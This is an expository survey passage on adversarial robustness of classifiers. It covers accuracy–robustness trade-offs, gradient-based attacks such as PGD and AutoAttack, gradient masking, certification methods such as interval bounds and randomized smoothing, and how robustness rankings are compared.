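*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) introduces a simple distribution on which accurate classifiers are fragile. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label with probability 0.95 and has the opposite sign otherwise. Many weak features each follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of $\eta$ times the label, where $\eta$ is small. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) compares two linear classifiers on this distribution, one that averages the weak features and one that uses only the strong feature.

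Suppose there are 100 weak features and $\eta$ is 0.2. Each weak feature matches the label's sign only 58% of the time. The average of all 100 has a mean of 0.2 times the label and a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign is right unless it falls more than two standard deviations from its mean in the direction opposite the label. The averaging classifier therefore has a clean accuracy of 97.7%, compared with 95% for the strong-feature classifier.

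The averaging classifier gives each weak feature a weight of 1/100, so its L1 norm is 1 and an infinity-norm attack lowers every margin by $\epsilon$. Its robust accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.2-\epsilon}{0.1}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The strong-feature classifier also has an L1 norm of 1, but its margin is 1 on every input it gets right. An attacker can't change any of those predictions until $\epsilon$ reaches 1.

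The two robust accuracies are equal when $(0.2-\epsilon)/0.1=1.645$, which gives an $\epsilon$ of about 0.036. The averaging classifier is more robust at smaller $\epsilon$, and the strong-feature classifier is more robust at larger $\epsilon$. The table adds the Bayes classifier for this distribution, which is also linear, with a weight of 2.94 on the strong feature and 0.4 on each weak one.

| $\epsilon$ (infinity norm) | Averaging | Strong feature | Bayes |
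|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 95% | 99.2% |
| 0.1 | 84.1% | 95% | 93.3% |
| 0.2 | 50.0% | 95% | 69.5% |
| 0.4 | 2.3% | 95% | 5.7% |

An $\epsilon$ of 0.4 is less than half the standard deviation of one weak feature, but it is twice $\eta$, so the attacker can shift every weak feature's mean from 0.2 to −0.2. A positive input then has weak features typical of a negative one. Averaging the features cancels their random variation but not the attack, because the attack shifts them all in the same direction.

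With 10,000 weak features and an $\eta$ of 0.02, the averaging classifier again has a clean accuracy of 97.7%, but its robust accuracy falls to 2.3% at an $\epsilon$ of only 0.04. Under L2, its robust accuracy is $\Phi(2-\epsilon)$ in both cases. The extra features help only an attacker who can change every feature by the full $\epsilon$, as L∞ allows.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no other classifier on this distribution, linear or not, can be both highly accurate and robust. If $\epsilon$ is at least $2\eta$, robust accuracy is at most 19 times clean error. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

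The 19 comes from comparing genuine negative inputs with positive inputs whose weak features the attacker has shifted to look negative. The weak features have the same distribution in both groups, but the strong feature is +1 in 95% of the shifted positives and only 5% of the negatives. A classifier that labels a shifted positive correctly will mislabel any negative with the same features. Any given combination of features is at most 95/5 = 19 times as common among the shifted positives as among the negatives.

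Which of these classifiers we get depends on the training method. For support vector machines, a type of linear classifier, Tsipras and colleagues proved that, with $\eta$ at least $4/\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ weak features, standard training gives a clean accuracy above 99% but a robust accuracy below 1% at $\epsilon = 2\eta$. Adversarial training gives 95% for both. They saw similar behaviour in linear classifiers on MNIST, where standard training gave weight even to pixels with little relation to the label. Standard training on only the more informative pixels also produced a robust classifier, though its clean accuracy was somewhat lower.

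### How changing the norm affects the ranking

Göpfert and colleagues proposed plotting robust error against $\epsilon$ as a robustness curve, instead of reporting it at a single $\epsilon$. They showed that for a linear classifier, a change of norm only stretches or compresses this curve. Risse and colleagues extended the result to every $p$-norm with $p$ of at least 1. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the duals of $p_1$ and $p_2$, then

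$$\text{robust error}_{p_1}(\epsilon)=\text{robust error}_{p_2}(c\,\epsilon),\qquad c=\frac{\|w\|_{q_1}}{\|w\|_{q_2}}$$

This follows from the minimum-distance formula. Changing the norm changes the denominator, which is the same for every input, so it multiplies all the minimum distances by the same factor.

But the factor $c$ depends on the weights, so it differs between classifiers. For the averaging classifier with 100 weak features, the weights have an L1 norm of 1, an L2 norm of 0.1 and an infinity norm of 0.01. Its curve is therefore 10 times as wide under L2 as under the infinity norm, and 100 times as wide under L1. The strong-feature classifier has a single weight of 1, so its curve is the same under all three norms.

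| $\epsilon$ | Strong feature, any norm | Averaging, infinity norm | Averaging, L2 | Averaging, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.2 | 95% | 50.0% | 96.4% | 97.6% |
| 0.4 | 95% | 2.3% | 94.5% | 97.5% |
| 1 | 0% | about 0% | 84.1% | 97.1% |

The curves cross at an $\epsilon$ of about 0.036 under the infinity norm and about 0.36 under L2. Under L2 they cross again at 1, where the strong-feature classifier fails completely and the averaging classifier is still right on 84% of inputs. Under L1, the averaging classifier doesn't fall to 95% until about 3.6, after the strong-feature classifier has already failed, so the averaging classifier is ahead at every $\epsilon$. Risse and colleagues give another example, in which two linear classifiers separate the data perfectly and their curves cross under L2 but not under the infinity norm. They also found trained networks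 whose curves cross.

The rescaling result fails for curved boundaries. Göpfert and colleagues used a classifier whose decision boundary is a parabola, and placed all the data at an L2 distance of 1 from it. The L2 curve jumps from no error to 100% at a single $\epsilon$. Under L1 and the infinity norm, the same points vary in their distance from the boundary, so those curves rise in steps. Göpfert and colleagues concluded that linear classifiers are "not a sufficient tool" for understanding robustness in general, because this effect of the norm does not appear with them.

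### Perturbations that leave the true score unchanged

If the true rule is linear and known, a formula can exclude perturbations that change the right answer. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, assume that the label depends on a true linear score $w_\star\cdot x$, and call an attack consistent if it changes the prediction but not this score. If the true score determines the label without noise, the robust error from consistent perturbations alone equals ordinary robust error at a smaller perturbation size, $\rho\epsilon$, where

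$$\rho=\frac{\min_\nu\|w-\nu w_\star\|_q}{\|w\|_q}$$

The numerator measures the part of the classifier's weights that no multiple of the true weights can account for. If the classifier has learned the true rule exactly, $\rho$ is zero and consistent attacks are impossible.

Suppose the true rule uses one feature, and a classifier gives that feature a weight of 1 and each of 100 irrelevant features a weight of 0.01. Under the L2 norm, $\rho$ is about 0.1, so an attacker who must preserve the true score can change the classifier's score only about a tenth as much as an attacker without that constraint. Under the infinity norm, $\rho$ is 0.5, because the 100 small weights sum to 1, which equals the weight on the relevant feature.

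Keeping the score fixed is stricter than keeping the label fixed, so Vilucchio and colleagues treat their measure as a lower bound on the error from label-preserving attacks. They use ordinary robust error as the upper bound.

### From linear classifiers to deep networks

A deep network has no single weight vector, but its loss changes almost linearly under a very small perturbation. The largest increase in loss is therefore approximately $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*). For the infinity norm, the dual norm is the L1 norm. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard architectures before training, the gradient's L1 norm grows as the square root of the number of input dimensions. Doubling an image's height and width would then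 double the effect of a small attack on these untrained networks. The approximation can fail at a larger $\epsilon$, because the gradient may change within the ball.

High dimension alone does not make even a linear classifier fragile. If the distribution had 10,000 weak features and $\eta$ stayed at 0.2, the averaging classifier's robust accuracy at an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 would rise from 84% to almost 100%. The attack would still lower the margin by 0.1, but the average would vary much less. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) makes a similar objection to the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues, and describes classes of images on which linear models have no adversarial examples. It attributes adversarial examples to decision boundaries that lie close to the surface on which the data is concentrated. It also notes that the perturbations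 that fool logistic regression on MNIST look very different from those that fool a deep network on ImageNet.

A deep network may also be robust where every linear classifier fails. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, constructed tasks on which simple classifiers can be accurate but only more complex ones can be robust. In one of them, every feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label with probability 0.51. With 10,000 features, a classifier that adds them up has a clean accuracy of about 98%, which falls to about 2% at $\epsilon = 0.04$. If the classifier first rounds each feature to the nearer of +1 and −1, its accuracy stays at 98% for every $\epsilon$ below 1. Rounding is nonlinear, so no linear classifier can do this.

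Nakkiran suggested that the conflict between accuracy and robustness in practice may come from the classifiers used rather than the tasks. Morris and colleagues proved a bound on the distance between the most robust classifier and the Bayes classifier, which supports this view. They describe the conflict in the example of Tsipras and colleagues as one among linear classifiers, although the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier. The two results are compatible because the bound matters as $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero, while the theorem needs an $\epsilon$ of at least $2\eta$. The guarantee that Morris and colleagues give for finite training sets requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the input dimension, which is more than anyone could collect for images.

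Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a deep network can represent a function that is constant around each training point but differs between points, which a linear model cannot do. Training may not find such a function, however. They also found that penalties suited to linear models work poorly in deep ones. On MNIST, adversarial training with an $\epsilon$ of 0.25 gave good results, but L1 weight decay on the first layer prevented the network from fitting its training data even with a coefficient of 0.0025. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) reports that L2 weight decay made a small MNIST network more robust, but seemed to help less as models became more nonlinear.

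## Estimating the worst case with attacks and bounding it with proofs

A linear classifier's worst-case margin follows directly from its weights, but nobody has a comparable formula for a deep network. Researchers instead bound a network's robust accuracy from above with attacks, which search the epsilon ball for a misclassified point, and from below with certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation in the ball changes the prediction.

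### Why the exact worst case is out of reach

Most networks in this research use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as each unit's input stays on the same side of zero, the network is a linear function of the image, and a computer can find the worst point quickly. But some units' inputs can change sign within the ball. If 300 of them can, there are up to $2^{300}$ (about $10^{90}$) combinations of signs, and the worst point may have any of them.

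There is probably no fast, exact way to check every network. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, cite a 2017 proof by Katz and others that deciding whether a ReLU network is robust at a given input is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves all problems of this kind in a reasonable time. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that the running time of existing exact methods can grow exponentially with the size of the network. These results concern the hardest cases, and some networks are much easier to check.

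An attack doesn't need to find the worst point to be informative. If it finds a point in the ball with a loss of 2, the largest loss in the ball is at least 2. Averaged over the test set, the losses that an attack finds are therefore a lower bound on adversarial risk. Under the 0-1 loss, every image that the attack fools counts towards robust error, while an image that survives may still have an error that the attack missed. The share of images that survive, the accuracy under attack, is an upper bound on robust accuracy. The share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which someone has a certificate, the certified accuracy, is a lower bound:

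$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \text{accuracy under attack}$$

Suppose a network misclassifies 45 of 100 test images either before or after an attack, and a proof method certifies 30 of the others as robust. The remaining 25 may or may not be robust, so robust accuracy on these images is between 30% and 55%. A better attack can lower the upper bound and a better proof method can raise the lower bound, without any change to the network. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, point out that accuracy under attack therefore depends on when it is measured.

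### One-step and multi-step attacks

As a formula, the one-step sign attack of Goodfellow and colleagues is

$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x),y)\big)$$

The attack finds the exact worst case for a linear two-class classifier. In a deep network, however, the gradient changes as units switch on or off, so a direction that raises the loss near the original image may lower it near the edge of the ball.

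Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry and colleagues used, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Despite its name, it climbs the loss when used as an attack. It starts at the original image or at a random point in the ball, and then repeats the update

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x_t),y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns any point outside the ball to the nearest point inside it. Under the infinity norm, the projection just clips each pixel separately. Take a pixel with a value of 120, an $\epsilon$ of 8 and a step size of 2, all on the 0 to 255 scale. If the gradient's sign stays positive, the pixel reaches 128 after four steps from the original image. A fifth step would take it to 130, and the projection returns it to 128. The projection also keeps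 every pixel between 0 and 255. Under L2, the attack normally steps along the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length $\epsilon$ if it has become too long.

PGD can get stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss, although a worse point exists elsewhere in the ball. Suppose the input is a single number, originally 0, and $\epsilon$ is 1. The margin is 0.3 at 0 and falls steadily to 0.1 at 1. In the other direction, it rises to 0.4 at −0.5 and then falls to −0.2 at −1, where the classifier is wrong. A run that starts at 0 moves to 1, where the prediction is still correct. Only a run that starts between −1 and −0.5 finds the error. A random start falls in this range a quarter of the time, so a single run has a 75% chance of missing the error, and ten independent runs have a 5.6% chance of all missing it.

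This is why evaluators use random restarts and keep the worst point from any run. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD many times on the same images and found that the runs reached similar losses. They took this as evidence that attacks using only gradients would struggle to find much worse points. But this agreement is weaker evidence when all the runs rely on the same faulty gradients.

### When gradients mislead

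A gradient attack can fail on a classifier that isn't robust. The earlier linear classifier, with weights 2, −1 and 0.5, gives a positive input a score of 1, and an $\epsilon$ of 0.3 is enough to change the prediction. Multiplying the weights and the constant by 200 leaves every prediction the same but raises the input's score to 200. The gradient of the logistic loss is then proportional to $1/(1+e^{200})$, or about $10^{-87}$, which rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack leaves the input unchanged and the classifier looks robust.

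Researchers call this gradient masking, and it can happen by accident. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences against adversarial examples from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

One of the six, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off some of the network's units each time it processes an image. The gradient from one run reflects one random selection of units, so a step that raises the loss for that selection may not raise it for the next. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over several runs to cancel out the randomness, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% at an $\epsilon$ of 0.031, or about 8/255. Earlier attacks had missed these errors within the ball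 because they followed gradients that did not lead to them.

Evaluators can check for masking by raising $\epsilon$ above half the pixel range, where an attacker can make every image the same grey. The classifier can give that grey image only one label, and each class makes up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set, so robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is at most 10%. If accuracy under attack is still 40%, the attack has failed. An attack that passes this check may still work poorly at 8/255, where the search is harder.

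### AutoAttack

Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, which takes skill and makes results hard to compare. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, runs the same four attacks on every network and has no settings for the evaluator to tune.

| Part | How it searches |
|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | PGD with an automatic step size: when progress stalls, it halves the step and returns to the best point so far |
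| APGD with the difference-of-logits ratio | the same search with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores |
| Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) | looks for the nearest misclassified point, using a linear approximation of the decision boundary |
| Square Attack | changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help, without using gradients |

The difference-of-logits ratio deals with the rescaling problem. If $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores, the loss is

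$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{j\ne y}z_j}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

If the scores for cat, dog and ship are 2, 1 and 0, and cat is the true class, the loss is −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 200 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss is still −0.5 and its gradient does not vanish. In AutoAttack's standard version, this part uses a variant of the loss to target several wrong classes in turn. Square Attack needs only the network's outputs, so it can succeed where the gradients are useless, but it usually finds fewer errors than a gradient attack when the gradients are informative.

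The four attacks run in sequence, each only on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier ones, so testing a fragile network takes little computation. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measured this computation in queries, meaning forward or backward passes through the network. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack needed about 190 queries per image to reduce one network's accuracy to 0%, and about 6,700 for a network that kept 67.8% accuracy. The first network had been through adversarial training, but only against attacks that change a few pixels.

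AutoAttack has become the usual test, and the public leaderboard RobustBench relies on it. Its fixed design is also a limitation, since it produces one number at one $\epsilon$, does not indicate how many errors it missed, and cannot use extra computing time.

### Minimum-norm attacks and the attack frontier

A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, instead of the highest loss at a fixed $\epsilon$. The perturbation it finds may not be the smallest, so its size is an upper bound on the true minimum. The share of images for which this size exceeds $\epsilon$ is an upper bound on robust accuracy at $\epsilon$, and the same set of sizes gives the whole estimated robustness curve.

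Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, explain that robust accuracy at a fixed $\epsilon$ doesn't show how small a perturbation is enough to cause an error. One classifier may fail on every image only when the perturbation is close to $\epsilon$, while another may fail on every image after almost no change. Both have 0% robust accuracy at that $\epsilon$, but the average minimum distance to an error is much larger for the first.

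They also found that common software can give poor estimates of these distances. The PGD attacks in one popular toolbox continued to the full $\epsilon$ after the prediction had changed, which inflated the measured distance. Siedel and colleagues instead took small steps and stopped at the first error. Scionis and colleagues developed a version of APGD that keeps searching after the first error. When it finds an error, it shrinks the ball to the size of the successful perturbation and tries again. Otherwise, it expands the ball.

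Different attacks do best on different images. An earlier benchmark, AttackBench, therefore runs a pool of attacks and keeps the smallest successful perturbation for each image. The curve from these distances is the attack frontier, the lowest estimate of robust accuracy that the pool can produce at each $\epsilon$. To score a single attack, AttackBench compares the area under its curve with the area under the frontier:

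$$\text{optimality index}=\frac{a_0\,\epsilon_{\min}-A_{\text{attack}}}{a_0\,\epsilon_{\min}-A_{\text{frontier}}}$$

Here $a_0$ is clean accuracy, $\epsilon_{\min}$ is the smallest $\epsilon$ at which the frontier reaches zero, and both areas cover the range from 0 to $\epsilon_{\min}$. Suppose a network classifies two images correctly, and the smallest perturbations from the pool have sizes 2 and 4. The frontier reaches zero at 4, and the area under it is 3. An attack that needs perturbations of sizes 3 and 4 has an area of 3.5, so its index is (4 − 3.5)/(4 − 3), or 0.5. An attack that matches the frontier on every image has an index of 1.

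Scionis and colleagues used this index to build ensembles of attacks with a fixed number of queries per image. Their algorithm starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack would raise the average index most per extra query. They built the ensembles using 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each network and norm. For the infinity norm, the 12,000-query ensemble uses 7,500 queries on versions of their APGD attack and the rest on two other gradient methods.

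The table compares the 12,000-query ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out networks, at AutoAttack's usual perturbation sizes. Lower accuracy means a more successful attack.

| Norm | $\epsilon$ (CIFAR-10, ImageNet) | Ensemble matches or beats AutoAttack | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity norm | 8/255, 4/255 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points in AutoAttack's favour |
| L2 | 0.5, 3.0 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points in the ensemble's favour |
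| L1 | 12, 40 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points in the ensemble's favour |

In the infinity norm, the two methods never differed by more than 0.9 points on these networks. The researchers suggest that attacks in this norm have little room left to improve because the field has concentrated on it. The gap was larger in L2, where accuracy on one ImageNet network was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. AutoAttack had therefore overestimated that network's robust accuracy by at least 4.8 points.

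Over the whole curve, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack's index on 10 of the 13 networks in the infinity norm, 12 in L2 and all 13 in L1. This comparison slightly favours the ensembles, because the frontier comes from the same pool of attacks as they do. AutoAttack does not return distances, so the researchers had to interpolate its curve from runs at ten perturbation sizes.

An index near 1 means that an attack is close to the best in the pool, but the best in the pool may be far from the true worst case. Every attack in this pool uses gradients, so if a network masks its gradients, all of them may fail on the same images. The frontier will then be too high even though the index is still near 1. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot faithfully evaluate such defences, and suggest adding attacks that need no gradients. AutoAttack and the ensemble agree closely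 in the infinity norm, but they are not fully independent, because both rely heavily on APGD. Their agreement is good evidence for ordinary adversarially trained networks, which made up most of the sample, but weak evidence for unfamiliar kinds of defence.

### Certificates from intervals, lines and case splits

Certifying an image requires proving that the true class's score stays above every other class's score throughout the ball. Interval bound propagation is the method that attempts this with the least computation. It starts with the range of each pixel, computes the range of each unit in the next layer, and continues layer by layer to the scores. The resulting ranges always contain the true ones but may be much wider.

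A network with one input $x$ and two hidden units is enough to show why. Let its margin be

$$m=0.3+\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

with an original input of 0 and an $\epsilon$ of 1. When $x$ is negative, both units output zero and the margin is 0.3. When $x$ is positive, the margin is $0.3+x$. The true minimum is therefore 0.3, and the network is robust.

Interval propagation gives a range of 0 to 2 for the first unit and 0 to 1 for the second. It combines the lowest value of the first with the highest value of the second, which gives a margin of 0.3 + 0 − 1 = −0.7. No input can produce this combination, because the second unit reaches 1 only when $x$ is 1, where the first unit is 2. The proof fails because the method does not account for both units depending on the same input. In deeper networks, such errors build up from layer to layer.

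A linear relaxation keeps some of this information by bounding each unit with straight lines in $x$ instead of fixed numbers. Between −1 and 1, the second unit is never above $(x+1)/2$, the line through its two endpoints, and the first is never below $x/2$. Substituting these lines gives

$$m\ \ge\ 0.3+\frac{x}{2}-\frac{x+1}{2}=-0.2$$

The terms in $x$ cancel, so the bound is much tighter. It is still negative, but it would have been enough if the constant in the network had been 0.6 instead of 0.3.

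Branch and bound closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases. When $x$ is at most zero, both units are off and the margin is exactly 0.3. Otherwise, both units are on and the margin is $0.3+x$, which is at least 0.3. The margin is positive in both cases, so the network is certified. A verifier for a real network splits on one unit at a time, computes a bound for each case, and stops working on a case once its bound is positive. If it runs long enough, it either proves robustness or finds a counterexample, so it is a complete verifier. Interval propagation and linear relaxation alone are incomplete. When they fail to certify an image, an adversarial example may or may not exist.

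The number of cases can double with every split, so researchers set time limits. De Palma allowed up to 600 seconds per image. Whether that is enough depends largely on how the network was trained. Adversarial training reduces the loss at points an attack finds, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and it tends to produce networks that verifiers cannot handle. Certified training reduces an upper bound on the worst-case loss, computed by interval propagation or a similar method. This makes proofs easier but reduces clean accuracy.

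Interval bounds work better in training than linear ones, even though they are looser. De Palma attributes this to their being smoother and so easier to minimise. Recent methods combine attacks with interval bounds. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) first trained a teacher network adversarially, then trained a student with the same architecture on a weighted sum of two losses. One loss pushes the student's predictions on attacked images towards the teacher's predictions on clean ones, and the other is the interval upper bound. Reducing the weight on the interval bound raised clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but dropped sharply once the weight was reduced too far.

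### Certificates from Lipschitz bounds and random noise

Another kind of certificate uses a bound on how fast a network's scores can change. If a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can change each score by at most $L\epsilon$, then $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of the network, with score changes measured in the infinity norm. The true class's score may fall by $L\epsilon$ while a rival's rises by the same amount, so the prediction cannot change if the margin exceeds $2L\epsilon$. Computing the margin takes one pass through the network and no search.

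Finding a small enough valid $L$ is difficult. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid value, but ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024, even if the network's scores never change nearly that fast. Brau and colleagues describe how researchers avoid this by building networks from layers with a constant of 1. At an $\epsilon$ of 8/255, such a network needs a margin of only 16/255, or about 0.06. Training must still produce margins of that size, which is hard when the scores can change only slowly with the input.

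A lower bound must be proved, not just estimated. The popular CLEVER score estimates one by sampling gradients near an image and extrapolating statistically to the largest gradient. Siedel and colleagues point out that the sampling may miss the steepest region, so the score is not a guaranteed bound.

Randomized smoothing can certify networks that are too large for a verifier. It builds a new classifier out of an existing one by adding Gaussian noise to the image many times and taking a majority vote over the predictions. Let $p$ be the winning class's share of the vote and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. If an attacker moves the image by $\delta$, the share is still at least

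$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function as before. The worst case is a classifier whose decision boundary is a flat surface at right angles to $\delta$. The winning class keeps its majority as long as this share is above one half, so the certified radius is

$$\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With a $\sigma$ of 0.25, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and a share of 99%, the radius is 0.58.

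The guarantee is naturally in L2 because Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction. The overlap between the distributions of noisy images before and after the attack therefore depends only on the Euclidean length of the attacker's change, not on how it is divided among the pixels.

In high dimensions, the guarantee needs a large L2 radius to cover an infinity-norm ball. A perturbation that moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an L2 size of $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/255$, or 1.74. With a $\sigma$ of 0.25, a certificate of that radius would require the other classes to win fewer than about two votes in a trillion. Even 100,000 unanimous votes could certify a radius of only about 0.95 at 99.9% confidence. More noise would extend the radius, but Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues showed in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020) that it can also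 make the data harder to fit and lower accuracy.

The same mismatch appears outside image classification. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports certified L2 radii of 0.05 and 0.15 for a system that detects attacks on computer networks. Infinity-norm perturbations of 0.05 on the same data can have an L2 size of 0.19 to 0.26, which is larger than both radii, so the certificates do not cover all of these perturbations.

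L2 Lipschitz certificates are just as weak when converted to the infinity norm. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a network with 42.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 size of 108/255. Dividing by $\sqrt{3072}$ gives an infinity-norm size of about 1.9/255. The certificate therefore provides no guarantee at 8/255, where an infinity-norm attack reduced the network's accuracy to 21.0%.

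Smoothing also has practical drawbacks. The certificate applies to the majority vote, not the original network, every prediction requires many passes through the network, and the sampling leaves a small chance that a certificate is wrong. Mangal and colleagues note that researchers typically evaluate smoothing on only 1% of the ImageNet validation images because of the time required.

Any of these certificates can hold for a prediction that is wrong throughout the ball, so certified accuracy counts only certified images that the network also classifies correctly.

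### Certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack

The table compares certified accuracy with accuracy under AutoAttack for CIFAR-10, with an epsilon of 8/255 in the infinity norm. De Palma uses a teacher and student similar to those of Melis and colleagues, but De Palma's student learns from the teacher's internal features instead of its predictions.

| Network | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
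|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, Melis and colleagues | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| Student, Melis and colleagues | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| Teacher, De Palma | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| Student, De Palma | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |

De Palma's certified figures cover the first 500 test images. Melis and colleagues tested the verifier on only ten images for their teacher, and it certified none of them within 1,000 seconds per image.

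For the student of Melis and colleagues, the proofs show that robust accuracy on the test set is at least 35.8%, and the attack shows that it is at most 36.7%, so fewer than 1% of the images are undecided. The teacher's robust accuracy could be anywhere from about 0% to 42.0%. Its certified accuracy is low because the verifier ran out of time, so the low figure isn't evidence that the teacher is fragile. Brau and colleagues point out that, in general, being robust and being certifiable are logically independent.

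The student's 35.8% was the best certified result for an ordinary ReLU network in the comparison by Melis and colleagues. Most of the figures they compare with come from *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), which re-evaluated existing methods under uniform conditions because many earlier comparisons had used poorly tuned settings. Progress at this perturbation size has been slow. Plain interval training, one of the oldest methods, reached 35.3% when properly tuned. At 2/255 the gain is much larger, from 56.0% for interval training to 65.1% for the new student, whose accuracy under AutoAttack is 68.4%.

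Networks with a built-in Lipschitz constant do better at 8/255. SortNet, a design with a constant of 1 in the infinity norm, has a certified accuracy of 40.4%. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues raised this to 41.8% by adding ten million artificial images to the training data (*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, 2023). Clean accuracy was 54.8%.

The best results under attack are 26 points above SortNet's certified accuracy. Two of the CIFAR-10 networks that Scionis and colleagues tested kept 67.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, on 1,000 images. Weak proofs do not explain the whole difference, because certified training has also produced less robust networks. The students' accuracy under attack is below 37%, and better proofs could not raise their certified accuracy above that. The two teachers, which had no certified training, also reach only about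 42% under attack. They are seven-layer networks, so much of the difference probably comes from network size and training data.

### When a comparison amounts to proof

Classifier A is provably more robust than classifier B on a given test set, norm and $\epsilon$ if A's certified accuracy is higher than B's accuracy under attack, because certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. At 8/255, SortNet with the extra images has a certified accuracy of 41.8%, while the student model of Melis and colleagues has an accuracy of 36.7% under attack. SortNet's robust accuracy on these images is therefore at least 5 points higher.

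The same rule applies to a teacher model and its student. On MNIST with an $\epsilon$ of 0.3, Melis and colleagues' student model has a certified accuracy of 93.98%, and the teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack is 93.83%. The student is therefore more robust on the test set, even though the verifier could prove nothing about the teacher. But the guaranteed lead is only 15 images in 10,000, and a different sample of digits might reverse it.

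On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the teacher's accuracy under attack is 42.0% and the student's is 36.7%, but this does not prove that the teacher is more robust. Both figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy. A new attack could lower the teacher's by more than 5 points but the student's by less than 1 point, because nearly all of the student's 36.7% is certified. Comparing certified accuracies would be no better, since both are lower bounds and the teacher's mostly reflects the limits of the verifier.

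To save computing time, Scionis and colleagues suggest testing a new defence with the 4,000-query ensemble and rejecting it if its curve is already below that of an established defence under 12,000 queries. They call the result "already conclusive" because more queries can only lower the new defence's curve. That is true, but they overlook that a stronger attack could lower the established defence's curve by more. In their example, the established network has 66.7% at 8/255 and the candidate 36.0%. The difference makes rejection sensible, but it does not prove which network is more robust.

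The reliability of a lead in accuracy under attack depends on its size and on how well the attacks suit both networks. For adversarially trained networks in the infinity norm, switching between AutoAttack and the ensembles changed accuracy by less than a percentage point, so a lead of 10 points is unlikely to disappear, but a lead of 0.3 points may well. In the L2 norm, the switch changed one network's accuracy by almost 5 points, so a lead has to be larger to be equally reliable. If one of the networks uses randomness or components without useful gradients, even a large lead may be due to a failed attack, as it was for most of the defences that Athalye and colleagues examined.

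## Ranking classifiers at one perturbation size

Ranking classifiers requires one number for each, usually accuracy under attack at a fixed $\epsilon$. The best-known ranking of this kind is *RobustBench*. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain that they created it because more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples had appeared, and it was often unclear which defences worked and which only defeated the usual attacks.

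### The rules of RobustBench

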